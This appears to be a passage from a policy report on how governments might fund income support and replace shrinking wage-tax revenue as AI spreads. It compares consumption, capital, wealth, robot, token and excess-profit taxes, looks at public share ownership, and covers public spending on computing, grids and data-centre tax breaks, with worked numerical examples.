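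Limiting support to people who lose work to AI also raises a question of fairness. If a translator loses a job to a language model and a shop assistant in the same town loses one to online shopping, they have the same rent to pay, and it is hard to justify giving only the translator a year of support. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone who loses a job, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for support after a job loss "for any reason".

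Helping people whatever the cause of their job loss seems clearly better for unemployment insurance, which already works that way. The choice is harder for wage insurance and long retraining, because they cost more per person and many people who lose a job soon find a similar one. Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting such help to workers who show signs of a lasting loss, such as a mass layoff, falling employment in their occupation or a large drop in pay in the new job. A tax office can see the drop in pay in its own records without knowing the cause.

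## Which taxes and public assets could replace revenue from wages

Governments would have to pay for income support just as wages, which they tax most heavily, were shrinking. By the earlier estimates, a 10% fall in labour income would cost the American federal government about 1.2% of GDP a year, before counting any tax on the profits that replaced wages. Britain would lose 2.6% to 3.8% of GDP if its wage share halved over 45 years. Other taxes could raise that much, but economists disagree about which would be hard to avoid and which would slow the investment that growth depends on.

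The need for new taxes also depends on growth. Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, GDP grows so much that total pay in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Taxes on pay would then raise about the same amount, and the government would need new taxes only if it wanted spending to keep up with a much bigger economy.

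### Taxing spending first and AI capital later

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the most complete plan for replacing taxes on wages. In the first of the two stages described earlier, while people still buy most of what the economy produces, governments tax spending instead of wages. In the second, once AI systems use a growing share of output themselves, governments have to tax the systems' capital.

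The plan divides an investment's earnings into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the least an investor will accept, and rent is anything above it, such as the extra profit of a company with no competitors. If investors insist on 5% and a project earns 30%, a government could tax away most of the other 25 points and the project would still go ahead. A tax on the first 5 points would stop some projects. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to tax rents heavily wherever they can identify them and, if possible, to leave the normal return untaxed during the first stage.

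They also work out the most that a tax on wages could ever raise:

highest wage-tax revenue as a share of GDP = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

ε measures how much less people work when tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and 5% when it is 5%. No government comes near these limits, which would require tax rates of 77% or more. But as the labour share approaches zero, so does the revenue from these taxes, whatever the rate.

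A consumption tax can raise revenue for longer than a wage tax because it works like a wage tax combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. If the government adds 25% to all prices, someone paid $100,000 can buy goods worth $80,000 before tax, the same as under a 20% wage tax. Someone living on savings of $1 million can buy goods worth $800,000, whereas a wage tax would have taken nothing from them. The consumption tax doesn't reduce the return on saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. A 20% tax on investment income would cut a 5% return to 4%.

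Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that either a 37.5% consumption tax or a 31% flat tax on personal income could replace all federal, state and local taxes in the United States.

Consumption taxes have limits. As the rate rises, more people evade the tax, buy untaxed goods, or do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood suggest varying the rate between goods to offset this. If the government still could not raise enough from consumption taxes, a modest tax on the normal return to capital would become worthwhile, because it reaches wealthy owners.

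In the second stage, a tax on human spending would miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood treat AI capital like a growing forest and ask how much people should harvest each year. In the simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. Suppose AI systems own assets worth $100 billion, which grow to $120 billion in a year after subtracting what the systems use. A 4% tax takes $4.8 billion and leaves $115.2 billion to grow. If people care more about having a steady standard of living over time, they should take more now, because they will be much richer later. In Korinek and Lockwood's example of this case, the best rate is 11%, which would take about $13 billion of the $120 billion.

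### Objections to both stages

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School doubts that the first stage would be as novel as Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have a value added tax (VAT), and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl expects a much richer economy to need only fairly low tax rates, and considers the loss of work a bigger problem than the choice of tax. Korinek and Lockwood would spend the revenue on a universal basic income, but Weinzierl would rather subsidise work heavily, including work that is unpaid today but gives people a sense of purpose.

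Weinzierl objects to the second stage on two grounds. If people still control the AI systems, governments already know how to tax capital, and they do so partly because citizens would not accept an economy that left its richest owners untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood's model omits that reason for taxing capital. If people no longer control the systems, it is unclear why the systems would let anyone tax them. The second objection seems decisive if AI acts against its owners' wishes, but the plan still makes sense if a few people own the AI and reinvest nearly all its profits.

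Other models cast doubt on the order in which Korinek and Lockwood would bring in the taxes. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, simulated the American economy after machines became more productive. They found that the government should usually cut consumption tax, and raise it only if machines can replace unskilled workers very easily. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, asked what workers would choose if they could vote, and found that in the long run they would tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income. The disagreement is partly about whose welfare counts. Low capital taxes encourage investment, but workers who own no shares gain little from it unless it raises their wages. Investment in software that does their jobs may not.

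When the paper came out, Korinek had an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, and has since joined its economics team. The first stage would spare data centres and businesses' use of AI from special taxes, which would benefit AI companies, but the reasoning behind it is standard tax theory from the 1970s.

### The main options compared

| Tax | What the government charges it on | Who mostly bears it | Main way to avoid it | Effect on investment |
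|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax or VAT | household spending | everyone who spends, including pensioners | cash sales, buying abroad | small |
| Company profits | profits after write-offs | shareholders, and workers if capital leaves | booking profits in low-tax countries | negative, less so with immediate write-offs |
| Capital gains | rises in asset values, usually on sale | owners of shares and property | holding assets until death | some, through lower saving |
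| Wealth | the value of assets each year | the very rich | undervaluing private firms, moving away | negative for low-return assets |
| Robots or computing equipment | machines that firms own or use | firms, then their customers | relabelling machines, moving servers | strongly negative |
| AI output | text, images or subscriptions sold | users | running a model on one's own computer | small if businesses are exempt |
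| Excess profits | profits above the normal return | owners of dominant firms | moving patents and software abroad | none in theory |

### Consumption taxes in practice

Under a VAT, each firm charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax on its purchases, so only the final buyer pays. Britain's VAT, with a standard rate of 20%, raises 5.9% of GDP. If people did not change what they bought, replacing the 2.6% to 3.8% of GDP that Britain might lose would take a rate of 29% to 33%. The rate would not have to rise as far if Britain also taxed more of the spending that it now exempts or charges at a lower rate. In the United States, a federal VAT on all consumer spending, about two-thirds of GDP, could replace the 1.2% of GDP it might lose with a rate of less than 2%.

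A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend nearly everything they earn, but the way the government uses the revenue can reverse this. In the model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a consumption tax reduces income inequality if it pays for a basic income, but not if it pays for AI subsidies. Governments could also tax each household's income minus its saving, at rates that rise with spending. Pensioners would complain with some justification, because they paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spent their savings. Raising benefits to match the higher prices would use up part of the revenue.

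A consumption tax can also take a long time to collect. Suppose $100 of pay becomes $100 of profit, and that the worker would have spent $90 of it while the shareholder spends $30. A 20% VAT would have raised $15 from the worker but raises $5 from the shareholder. The shareholder will pay more VAT when they spend the rest, perhaps decades later, but the government has to borrow in the meantime. If the shareholder lives abroad, the government may never collect the other $10, which is why foreign ownership did so much damage in the model of Bastani and colleagues.

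### Taxes on profits, capital gains and wealth

Higher taxes on profits and capital gains would reach AI's gains sooner. The law professor Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, argues that existing taxes already cover most of the income of the rich, including about 60% of the income of the top 0.1%. He would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate to earlier levels and end the rule that wipes out the tax on capital gains when the owner dies, none of which would require a new kind of tax.

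Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15% of AI's gains, and their calculation shows which of these changes would matter most. They assume that half the gains are normal returns on new investment, which American law taxes at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. Companies pay 21% on this half, and shareholders pay an effective 9% on what remains, far below their ordinary rates, because they can defer or escape the tax. The combined rate on this half is 28%. The rates on the two halves average 19%, which Dynan and colleagues reduce to 15% to allow for evasion.

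Raising the corporate rate to 28% would lift the 15% to nearly 18% on the same assumptions. Taxing shareholders' gains at the full 25.9% would lift it to about 20%. Each added percentage point would lower debt in 2056 by about 4% of GDP, so the higher corporate rate would lower it by about 10% of GDP and the full tax on gains by about 20%. Both reductions would be smaller if investors responded by investing less. Collecting the full tax on gains would also require taxing them before owners sell.

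Some economists would tax wealth itself. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a California proposal to tax billionaires 5% of their wealth, spread over five years. They estimate that California's billionaires paid income tax worth 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025, so the proposal would have raised their payments about sixfold. A federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional, and some billionaires would leave a state that taxed their wealth.

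A wealth tax is also poorly suited to taxing those who gain most from AI, because it takes a smaller share of higher returns. A 1% tax takes a quarter of the return on a bond that pays 4%, but a twentieth of the return on a company that earns 20%. World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy* recommends taxing income from capital instead of wealth, and keeping corporate tax rates in line with other countries'.

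### Lower taxes on employing people

The American tax system gives firms a reason to replace workers with machines even when the machines are no better. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax on labour was 25.5%, while the tax on software and equipment had fallen to 5%, from about 20% in 2000. In 2025 Congress made permanent the immediate write-off that caused much of that fall, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

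Suppose a task costs an employer $100 with a worker, including $25.50 of tax, and $95 with software, including $4.75 of tax. The employer saves $5 by switching, and the government loses about $21. Without taxes, the worker would be cheaper, at $74.50 compared with $90.25 for the software. The government recovers the lost revenue only if the worker finds another job.

"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates that, in its model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to them would raise employment by 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The paper also calculates that capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 per job created, and that labour tax cuts would have created jobs for less than $46,000 each.

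These results conflict with Korinek and Lockwood's advice to leave the normal return untaxed. The main question is how much less people would save and invest if the tax on capital rose. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the damage from taxing capital builds up over time, while Acemoglu and co-authors start from an economy in which too few people have jobs and firms automate too much. Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that heavier taxes on investment would leave workers worse off. That is more likely to be true of taxes on machines that make workers more productive than of taxes on software that replaces workers at only slightly lower cost.

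Lower payroll taxes would reduce the bias without making machines more expensive. Abolishing them would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues, but the federal government would lose about 6% of GDP. Replacing that would take a consumption tax of about 9% on all household spending. Exempting only the first part of each worker's pay could cost less. American workers also see their pensions as earned by paying these taxes, so funding pensions from other revenue could weaken political support for them.

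Progressive income taxes add to the tax bias toward automating high-paid work. To the extent that employers bear these taxes, software has a bigger tax advantage over lawyers than over clerks. Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, study how governments should set taxes when machines take over work task by task.

### Robot taxes

Bill Gates, who proposes taxes on robots and on AI output, complained in August 2026 that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Most economists would rather not tax robots. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax final goods and incomes should generally not tax the things that firms use in production. For example, a tax on bread can raise the same money as a tax on ovens without leading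 bakers to use a more expensive method.

A robot tax is also bad at raising money and protecting jobs at the same time. If a task costs $100 with a worker and $95 with a machine, a 10% tax on the machine raises its cost to $104.50, so the worker keeps the job and the government collects nothing. If the machine costs $50, the tax raises its cost to only $55, so the worker still loses the job and the government collects $5.

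Acemoglu and co-authors want a tax of about 10% on automation to stop firms from replacing workers when the savings are small. In their model, the tax would raise employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 percentage points. They see it as a correction for a tax system that favours machines, and there would be little reason for it if the government taxed labour and capital at the rates they prefer.

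Several models make an exception for a limited time or under certain conditions:

- Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who are too late in their careers to change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the tax should end, because younger people can choose other careers.
- Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) uses a robot tax to narrow the gap between wages, so that the government can rely less on income taxes. As *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises the result, the government should subsidise robots while automation is new and tax them as they become cheaper and inequality grows.
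- Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, would start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider manual jobs. Until then, the government can tax well-paid office workers to help manual workers without driving anyone out of an office. Once AI has pushed office pay low enough, a tax on AI helps to keep them there.

All three papers use a robot tax to change wages rather than to fund the government. Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the best robot tax is zero, because the harm from discouraging investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution.

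A tax office would also have to decide whether cash machines, which replaced bank clerks, and spreadsheets, which replaced bookkeepers, count as robots. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation. Cutting a credit is much easier to administer than taxing robots because firms have to apply for the credit. Governments that want to slow automation could start by withdrawing such tax breaks.

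### Taxes on computing and AI output

A tax on AI chips or data centres has the same flaw as a robot tax, because it falls on equipment that firms use in production. Korinek and Lockwood would save it for their second stage. They look more favourably on a tax on AI output, such as a charge on each token (the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure use), if businesses are exempt. If a bank, its lawyers and its software supplier all paid the tax, each would pass it on, and the bank's customers would pay it several times over.

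Exempting businesses from a tax on AI services makes the tax sounder but leaves little to tax. If 100 million Americans each paid $20 a month for an AI service, a 20% tax would raise $4.8 billion a year. A one-tenth fall in labour income would reduce revenue by 1.2% of GDP, or around $400 billion. Taxing business use would raise far more than taxing consumers alone, but it would slow the adoption that is supposed to make the country richer.

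A flat charge per token would also fall much more heavily on cheaper models. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 500% to one that costs 20 cents. Firms could avoid the charge by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers, where the tax office would find it hard to count tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price would be fairer, and an ordinary VAT already works that way. *Position* (2026) calls for more research on token taxes and treats consumption taxes as the main instrument for the first stage.

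Taxing AI may still make sense for reasons other than replacing revenue from wages. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such taxes could make companies pay for the harm they cause, compensate the people harmed and fund regulators. For instance, utilities already measure data centres' electricity use, and taxing it would encourage companies to use less. Faivre and Cen concede that it is hard to say which activities count as AI.

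### Taxes on excess profits

In theory, a tax on rents is the best way to tax AI companies, since it takes only profit beyond what investors needed to make the investment. American corporation tax is already close to this. A firm that writes off its whole investment at once, as in the earlier server example, in effect pays no tax on a normal return and 21% on anything above it.

Firms that can deduct interest as well as write off equipment immediately get a small subsidy for borrowing to buy it. A firm borrows $100 at 5%, buys servers and writes off the full cost, which cuts its tax bill by $21. A year later the servers have earned $105, and after deducting $5 of interest the firm pays $21 in tax. The government has in effect given the firm an interest-free loan of $21 for a year. Ending the interest deduction for firms that use immediate write-offs would remove the subsidy without taxing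 normal returns.

Telling rents apart from rewards for risk is harder. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth is worth $11 billion, a 10% return overall. A tax office that looks only at the tenth company sees a profit of $10 billion. A 50% tax on that profit would leave the investors with $6 billion of the $10 billion they put in, and they would not invest again. If the government also refunded half of the $9 billion in losses, they would end up with $10.5 billion. Governments rarely refund losses so generously.

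Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a tax on AI companies' rents would raise, because that depends on whether the companies can charge monopoly prices. If they can, the rents could be very large, though some may go to chip makers. If they have to sell AI at cost, there will be no rents to tax, and governments would have to rely on consumption taxes to tax the gains from AI.

### Capital that can move

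A government that taxes capital more heavily than its neighbours may lose some of it. Suppose investors can earn 5% after tax anywhere in the world. To attract them, a project must earn 6.7% before tax if the tax rate is 25%, and 8.3% if it is 40%. Raising the rate from 25% to 40% would therefore drive away projects that earn between 6.7% and 8.3%. Local workers would bear part of the cost because they would have less equipment to work with. This is why Dynan and colleagues expect higher capital taxes to raise less money and do more harm to growth if other countries do not raise theirs too.

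AI companies can also move their profits to a low-tax country without moving their engineers or customers. Their most valuable assets are software and patents, which a subsidiary in that country can own.

The global minimum tax was supposed to limit this. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with revenue of over €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company booked $10 billion of profit in a country that taxed it at 5%, other countries could collect the other $1 billion or so. The United States withdrew its support in 2025, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries do this. A low-tax country can still collect the top-up itself, and many now do, but if it doesn't, any further tax depends on American law.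 As most of the largest AI companies are American, the minimum tax protects other governments' revenue from AI much less than they had hoped.

Taxes based on where customers live are harder for companies to avoid, because a company cannot move its customers. VAT works this way, as do digital services taxes, which take a percentage of large technology companies' revenue from a country's users. But digital services taxes are vulnerable to political pressure. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

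### Owning shares instead of taxing them

Governments could also use a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments like the one in which Norway saves its oil revenue, to own part of the companies that gain from AI. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages over taxes. A later government can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares, voters may regard dividends as something they have earned, and companies that try to reduce their tax bills still want to pay their shareholders.

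A government short of money would struggle to buy the shares because it has no oil revenue to save. If it buys them with borrowed money, it makes a leveraged bet and keeps the gains or losses. The table is based on an assumed borrowing rate of 4% and an average annual share return of 7%.

| Shares bought with borrowed money (% of GDP) | Interest (% of GDP) | Gain after interest in an average year | Result if shares rise 25% | Result if shares fall 20% |
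|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +4.2 | −4.8 |
| 40 | 1.6 | +1.2 | +8.4 | −9.6 |

Doubling the government's expected income would also double its possible losses. With the usual swings in share prices, the fund would have roughly a three-in-ten chance of earning less than its borrowing cost over ten years, and about a one-in-six chance over thirty. The extra debt might also raise the interest rate on all government borrowing. By Swagel's rule of thumb, if the United States borrowed another 20% of GDP, higher interest on its other debt would eventually cancel out more than half of the 0.6% gain. The true effect should be smaller, because the government would put the borrowed money back into the capital markets.

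Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because shares would pay most if AI moved income from wages to profits. But if AI disappoints and share prices collapse, the fund would lose money just as capital gains tax receipts fell and lenders grew nervous, adding to the losses of a government that already had little fiscal room. Budget forecasts could hide this danger. If officials counted the expected 7% return as income without allowing for risk, borrowing to buy shares would appear to make money safely.

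Buying the shares with tax revenue avoids the extra debt but leaves less money for other spending. Governments could instead take the shares as a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, propose a one-off payment in shares by companies that make generative AI. If a company with 100 million shares gave the government 5 million new ones, existing shareholders would own about 4.8% less of it. The company would need no cash and could not avoid the tax by moving its profits abroad. However, investors might fear that the government would demand another payment later, and the law would have to define an AI company. Other proposals would avoid the need for a definition by applying the levy to all firms.

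The fund's managers would also have to decide whether to invest in private companies. Much of AI's value builds up before companies sell shares to the public, and privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A fund that bought only listed shares would miss those early gains, but one that backed start-ups would make some embarrassing losses. Politicians might also press the fund to favour particular companies.

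Governments could put the shares into individual accounts instead. Citizens might hold claims on a state fund, which they could not sell but which would become a pension in old age. Or they might own ordinary index funds that they could sell at any time. Index funds would feel more like real ownership, but some people would sell early or invest badly.

The United States has begun giving children small investment accounts. Under the 2025 tax law, the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18. Paying out $15,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate would require a $375,000 account. Accounts that size for all 267 million American adults would total about $100 trillion, or three times GDP.

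### What governments and companies have proposed

Few governments have passed new taxes on AI. Faivre and Cen believe Virginia has the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make large AI companies pay a one-off tax in shares. Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax. The Senate could pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other AI laws need 60 votes out of 100. Michel (2026) opposes new AI taxes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, but sees support for them growing in both parties.

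Some of the larger tax changes of the past two years have widened the gap between taxes on pay and on capital, and others have narrowed it. The United States made its write-offs for equipment permanent, which increased the tax advantage of machines. Britain raised employers' National Insurance from 13.8% to 15% in April 2025, which makes workers more expensive to employ. It also raised most dividend tax rates by two percentage points from April 2026, which narrows the gap.

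OpenAI warns in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* that AI could shrink the tax base that pays for social security and health care. According to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*, OpenAI suggests taxes on automated labour and incentives for firms that keep and retrain workers, modelled on existing tax breaks for research. Faivre and Cen write that an OpenAI policy paper revives the American Equity Fund, chief executive Sam Altman's idea for sharing the gains from owning AI capital. Altman's original 2021 version would have required all companies above a certain size to pay 2.5% of their market value into the fund each year, in shares.

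OpenAI has an interest in how governments design these measures. Its customers would pay much of a tax on automated labour, and a levy on every large company would spread the cost far beyond the AI industry. A fund that gave voters a share of company profits might also make them less keen to restrict AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is open about a similar motive. He tells billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed progressive tax, they will get a badly designed one.

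## Public investment in power, computing and networks

Governments are already spending on AI, or giving up revenue for it, before most of the proposed taxes exist. Much of the spending goes through the capital budget, which pays for long-lasting assets. Governments build or support some of the electricity grids, computing centres and broadband that AI needs. Many American states also waive taxes to attract private data centres. And AI makes ordinary public works harder to plan because, for example, nobody knows how many people will still commute to an office in twenty years.

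### When an investment pays for itself

An investment pays for itself if the extra tax it brings in covers the interest on its cost and the replacement of the asset as it wears out:

tax share of extra GDP × annual return ≥ interest rate + depreciation rate

A project's annual return is the GDP it adds each year as a percentage of its cost. Suppose a government borrows £1 billion at 4% for a power line that loses 3% of its value a year and adds £150 million a year to GDP, a return of 15%. If the government collects 35% of extra GDP in tax, it receives £52.5 million a year. Interest and depreciation come to £70 million, so the budget loses £17.5 million a year, although the country as a whole gains £80 million after these costs. The line would need a return of 20% for the tax to cover them.

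Inflation can change the answer. Tax revenue and replacement costs rise with prices, but the £1 billion debt does not. If two points of the 4% interest rate only make up for inflation, the annual cost after inflation is 5%, and the line only just pays for itself over its life. It still widens the deficit in the early years, when a government short of money can least afford it.

Required returns vary greatly between assets, mostly because some wear out much faster than others. The last column of the table shows a poorer country that borrows at a higher rate and collects less tax.

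| Asset | Assumed life | Return needed with 4% interest and a 35% tax share | Return needed with 8% interest and a 15% tax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line | 33 years | 20% | 73% |
| Data-centre building | 20 years | 26% | 87% |
| AI chips | 5 years | 69% | 187% |

Whether a government can afford an investment also depends on whether users pay for it. Power companies usually recover the cost of new lines through customers' bills, so a country can expand its grid with little direct effect on the budget. Free computing for researchers brings in no revenue, and the chips need replacing several times during the life of the building that houses them.

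### Public computing

Britain has promised up to £2 billion for public computing, according to UKRI, the state research funder. Of this, £1 billion will expand the AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers for researchers, twentyfold by 2030. Up to £750 million will pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The whole programme costs about 0.06% of one year's GDP, so it hardly affects the national debt. It is less clear whether the spending will achieve much.

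*DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (National Audit Office, March 2026) found that officials had been too slow to replace the ageing national supercomputer, which will close 13 months before its replacement in Edinburgh can start work. UKRI believes it can limit the harm to researchers. The £750 million for the Edinburgh machine covers construction and only five years of operation, so ministers will soon have to decide whether to pay for another.

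Some earlier business cases for research facilities seriously underestimated the difficulty of the work, and UKRI fixed budgets before it understood the costs. One project to upgrade an aircraft had spent £46 million of its £49 million budget when UKRI decided to retire the plane. The auditors also found that cost-benefit estimates were little help in choosing between projects, because nobody can reliably value discoveries in advance. Nobody could reliably apply the self-financing test to these projects either.

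Spending on new machines also leaves less money for repairs. English universities would need about £5.6 billion to restore their research facilities to full working order. UKRI gave universities £233 million in 2025–26 for new and existing facilities. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 24 years even if universities spent all the money on repairs.

The European Union has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Its plan for much larger "gigafactories" is at risk of stalling because of tight budgets, delays and dependence on the American chip maker Nvidia, according to Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026) in *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks*. Much of what a government spends on foreign chips adds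 to another country's GDP, so the project's economic benefit to the EU depends almost entirely on how people use the computers.

### Who pays for the grid

Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024 and may use 9% to 17% by 2030. Their effect on other people's bills depends on how much the power company has to build. Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on plants and lines, and sells 1 million megawatt-hours that each need $40 of fuel. It has to charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours. If existing plants and lines can supply them, the $60 million is spread over more sales and the average price falls to $88. If the company has to spend another $30 million a year on new plants and lines, the average price rises to $112.

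Until recently, data centres seem usually to have lowered household electricity prices in the United States. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut average household prices by about 6%. Cheap power also attracts data centres, so to separate the two effects they used the length of motorway planned for each state in 1947, which predicts where data centres went but should not itself affect power prices. The prediction is fairly weak, and two of the three work for the power industry's research institute. They also warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

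Some places are already short of power. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, the cost of power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. The increase comes to about $190 per person, and data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of it.

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that the centres were paying their full share of current costs. But the commission expected that unconstrained demand would double the state's electricity use within ten years, and that the new plants and lines would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Meeting even half of that demand would require a large new gas plant every two years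 for 15 years, if the state set aside its clean energy law.

China's state grid companies plan to spend 5 trillion yuan ($722 billion), about 4% of GDP, on an expansion that the rating agency Moody's links to AI and data centres, according to *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026). Much of the expansion would be useful even if AI demand fell short, because the grid also serves factories, homes and electric cars.

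### Tax breaks for data centres

Nearly three-quarters of American states offer data centres tax breaks, most often an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Owners replace AI computers every three to five years, so the exemption keeps costing states revenue long after the building is finished. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimates that the owner of a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). A 6% sales tax on that would raise $60 million a year.

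States have been bad at forecasting the cost of tax breaks for data centres. In 2023 Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025, but it cost more than $1 billion, according to AJC's *Data Surge* (2026), a newspaper series from Atlanta. Virginia's data centres saved $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $1.9 billion in 2025, by their own reports to the state. Data centres received 53% of Virginia's spending on business incentives over a decade, Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports. Because a tax break does not appear in the budget as spending, legislators can easily miss its growth. Hong cites a finding by the campaign group Good Jobs First that at least 14 states do not disclose what their tax breaks cost.

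Whether a tax exemption pays for itself depends on how many data centres would have come without it. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditors, estimates from data on all 50 states that 70% of Georgia's data centres would have come anyway. A 2022 study had assumed 10%. The exemption cost Georgia $474 million in state tax in fiscal year 2025, and the data centres it attracted brought in $41.5 million in other taxes.

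Justice and Shepherd put Georgia's net loss from its tax exemption for data centres at $433 million, but this is too high. Without the exemption, the state could have taxed only the 70% of data centres that would still have come, which would have raised about $332 million. The net loss was therefore about $290 million.

The table repeats this calculation for different shares of data centres that the exemption attracted. It adds Virginia, using estimates from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

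| Share of data centres that came because of the exemption | Georgia, state budget, fiscal year 2025 | Virginia, state and local budgets, five years' revenue from two years' investment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$290 million | −$0.7 billion |
| 75% | −$15 million | +$3.2 billion |
| 90% | +$77 million | +$4.5 billion |

The exemption breaks even in Georgia only if it attracted about 77% of the data centres. In Virginia about 38% is enough, partly because the Virginian figures include local property taxes and count five years of revenue from each year's investment. Virginia's tax department assumes 90%, a figure from a 2019 study by JLARC, but estimates a gain of only $1.3 billion because it also subtracts the full value of the exemption from the revenue that Virginia collects. Brookings' evidence suggests that 90% is too high for the largest sites. State incentives come to about 2% of construction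 investment where companies such as Amazon and Google build for themselves, and these companies choose sites for their power, land and fibre-optic cables. Incentives are worth 62% of investment where landlords build data centres to rent out, so the landlords' decisions probably depend on them much more.

The case for tax exemptions is weaker for the United States as a whole. If a tax break moves a data centre from Tennessee to Georgia, Georgia gains some revenue, Tennessee loses some, and the owner pays less tax.

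The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling sales tax exemptions for data centre equipment subsidies. It argues that a sales tax should fall on what households buy and that exempting business equipment is normal practice. This matches the economic theory behind the case against robot taxes. But the argument supports exempting every firm's equipment, and a state that exempts servers while taxing a small manufacturer's machines favours data centres.

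Georgia's exemption may have been good for its economy even though it was bad for the budget. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar of tax forgone between 2018 and 2030 adds $2.86 to the state's output, compared with $1.32 if the state had spent the dollar on public services. But the state collects only about 3 cents of tax on each extra dollar of output, so almost no plausible return would be large enough for the exemption to pay for itself.

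Virginia has kept its tax exemption for data centres but now taxes the electricity they use. The tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and can raise at most $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). This maximum is less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would pay about $9.6 million. Legislators are due to receive recommendations on the exemption by 15 December.

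Other states are also cutting tax breaks for data centres. Minnesota has ended its exemption for their electricity, and Washington State has ended its exemption for replacement equipment, according to Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson) reports that Washington's governor now wants to abolish the state's last exemption for new data centres.

### Local jobs and local taxes

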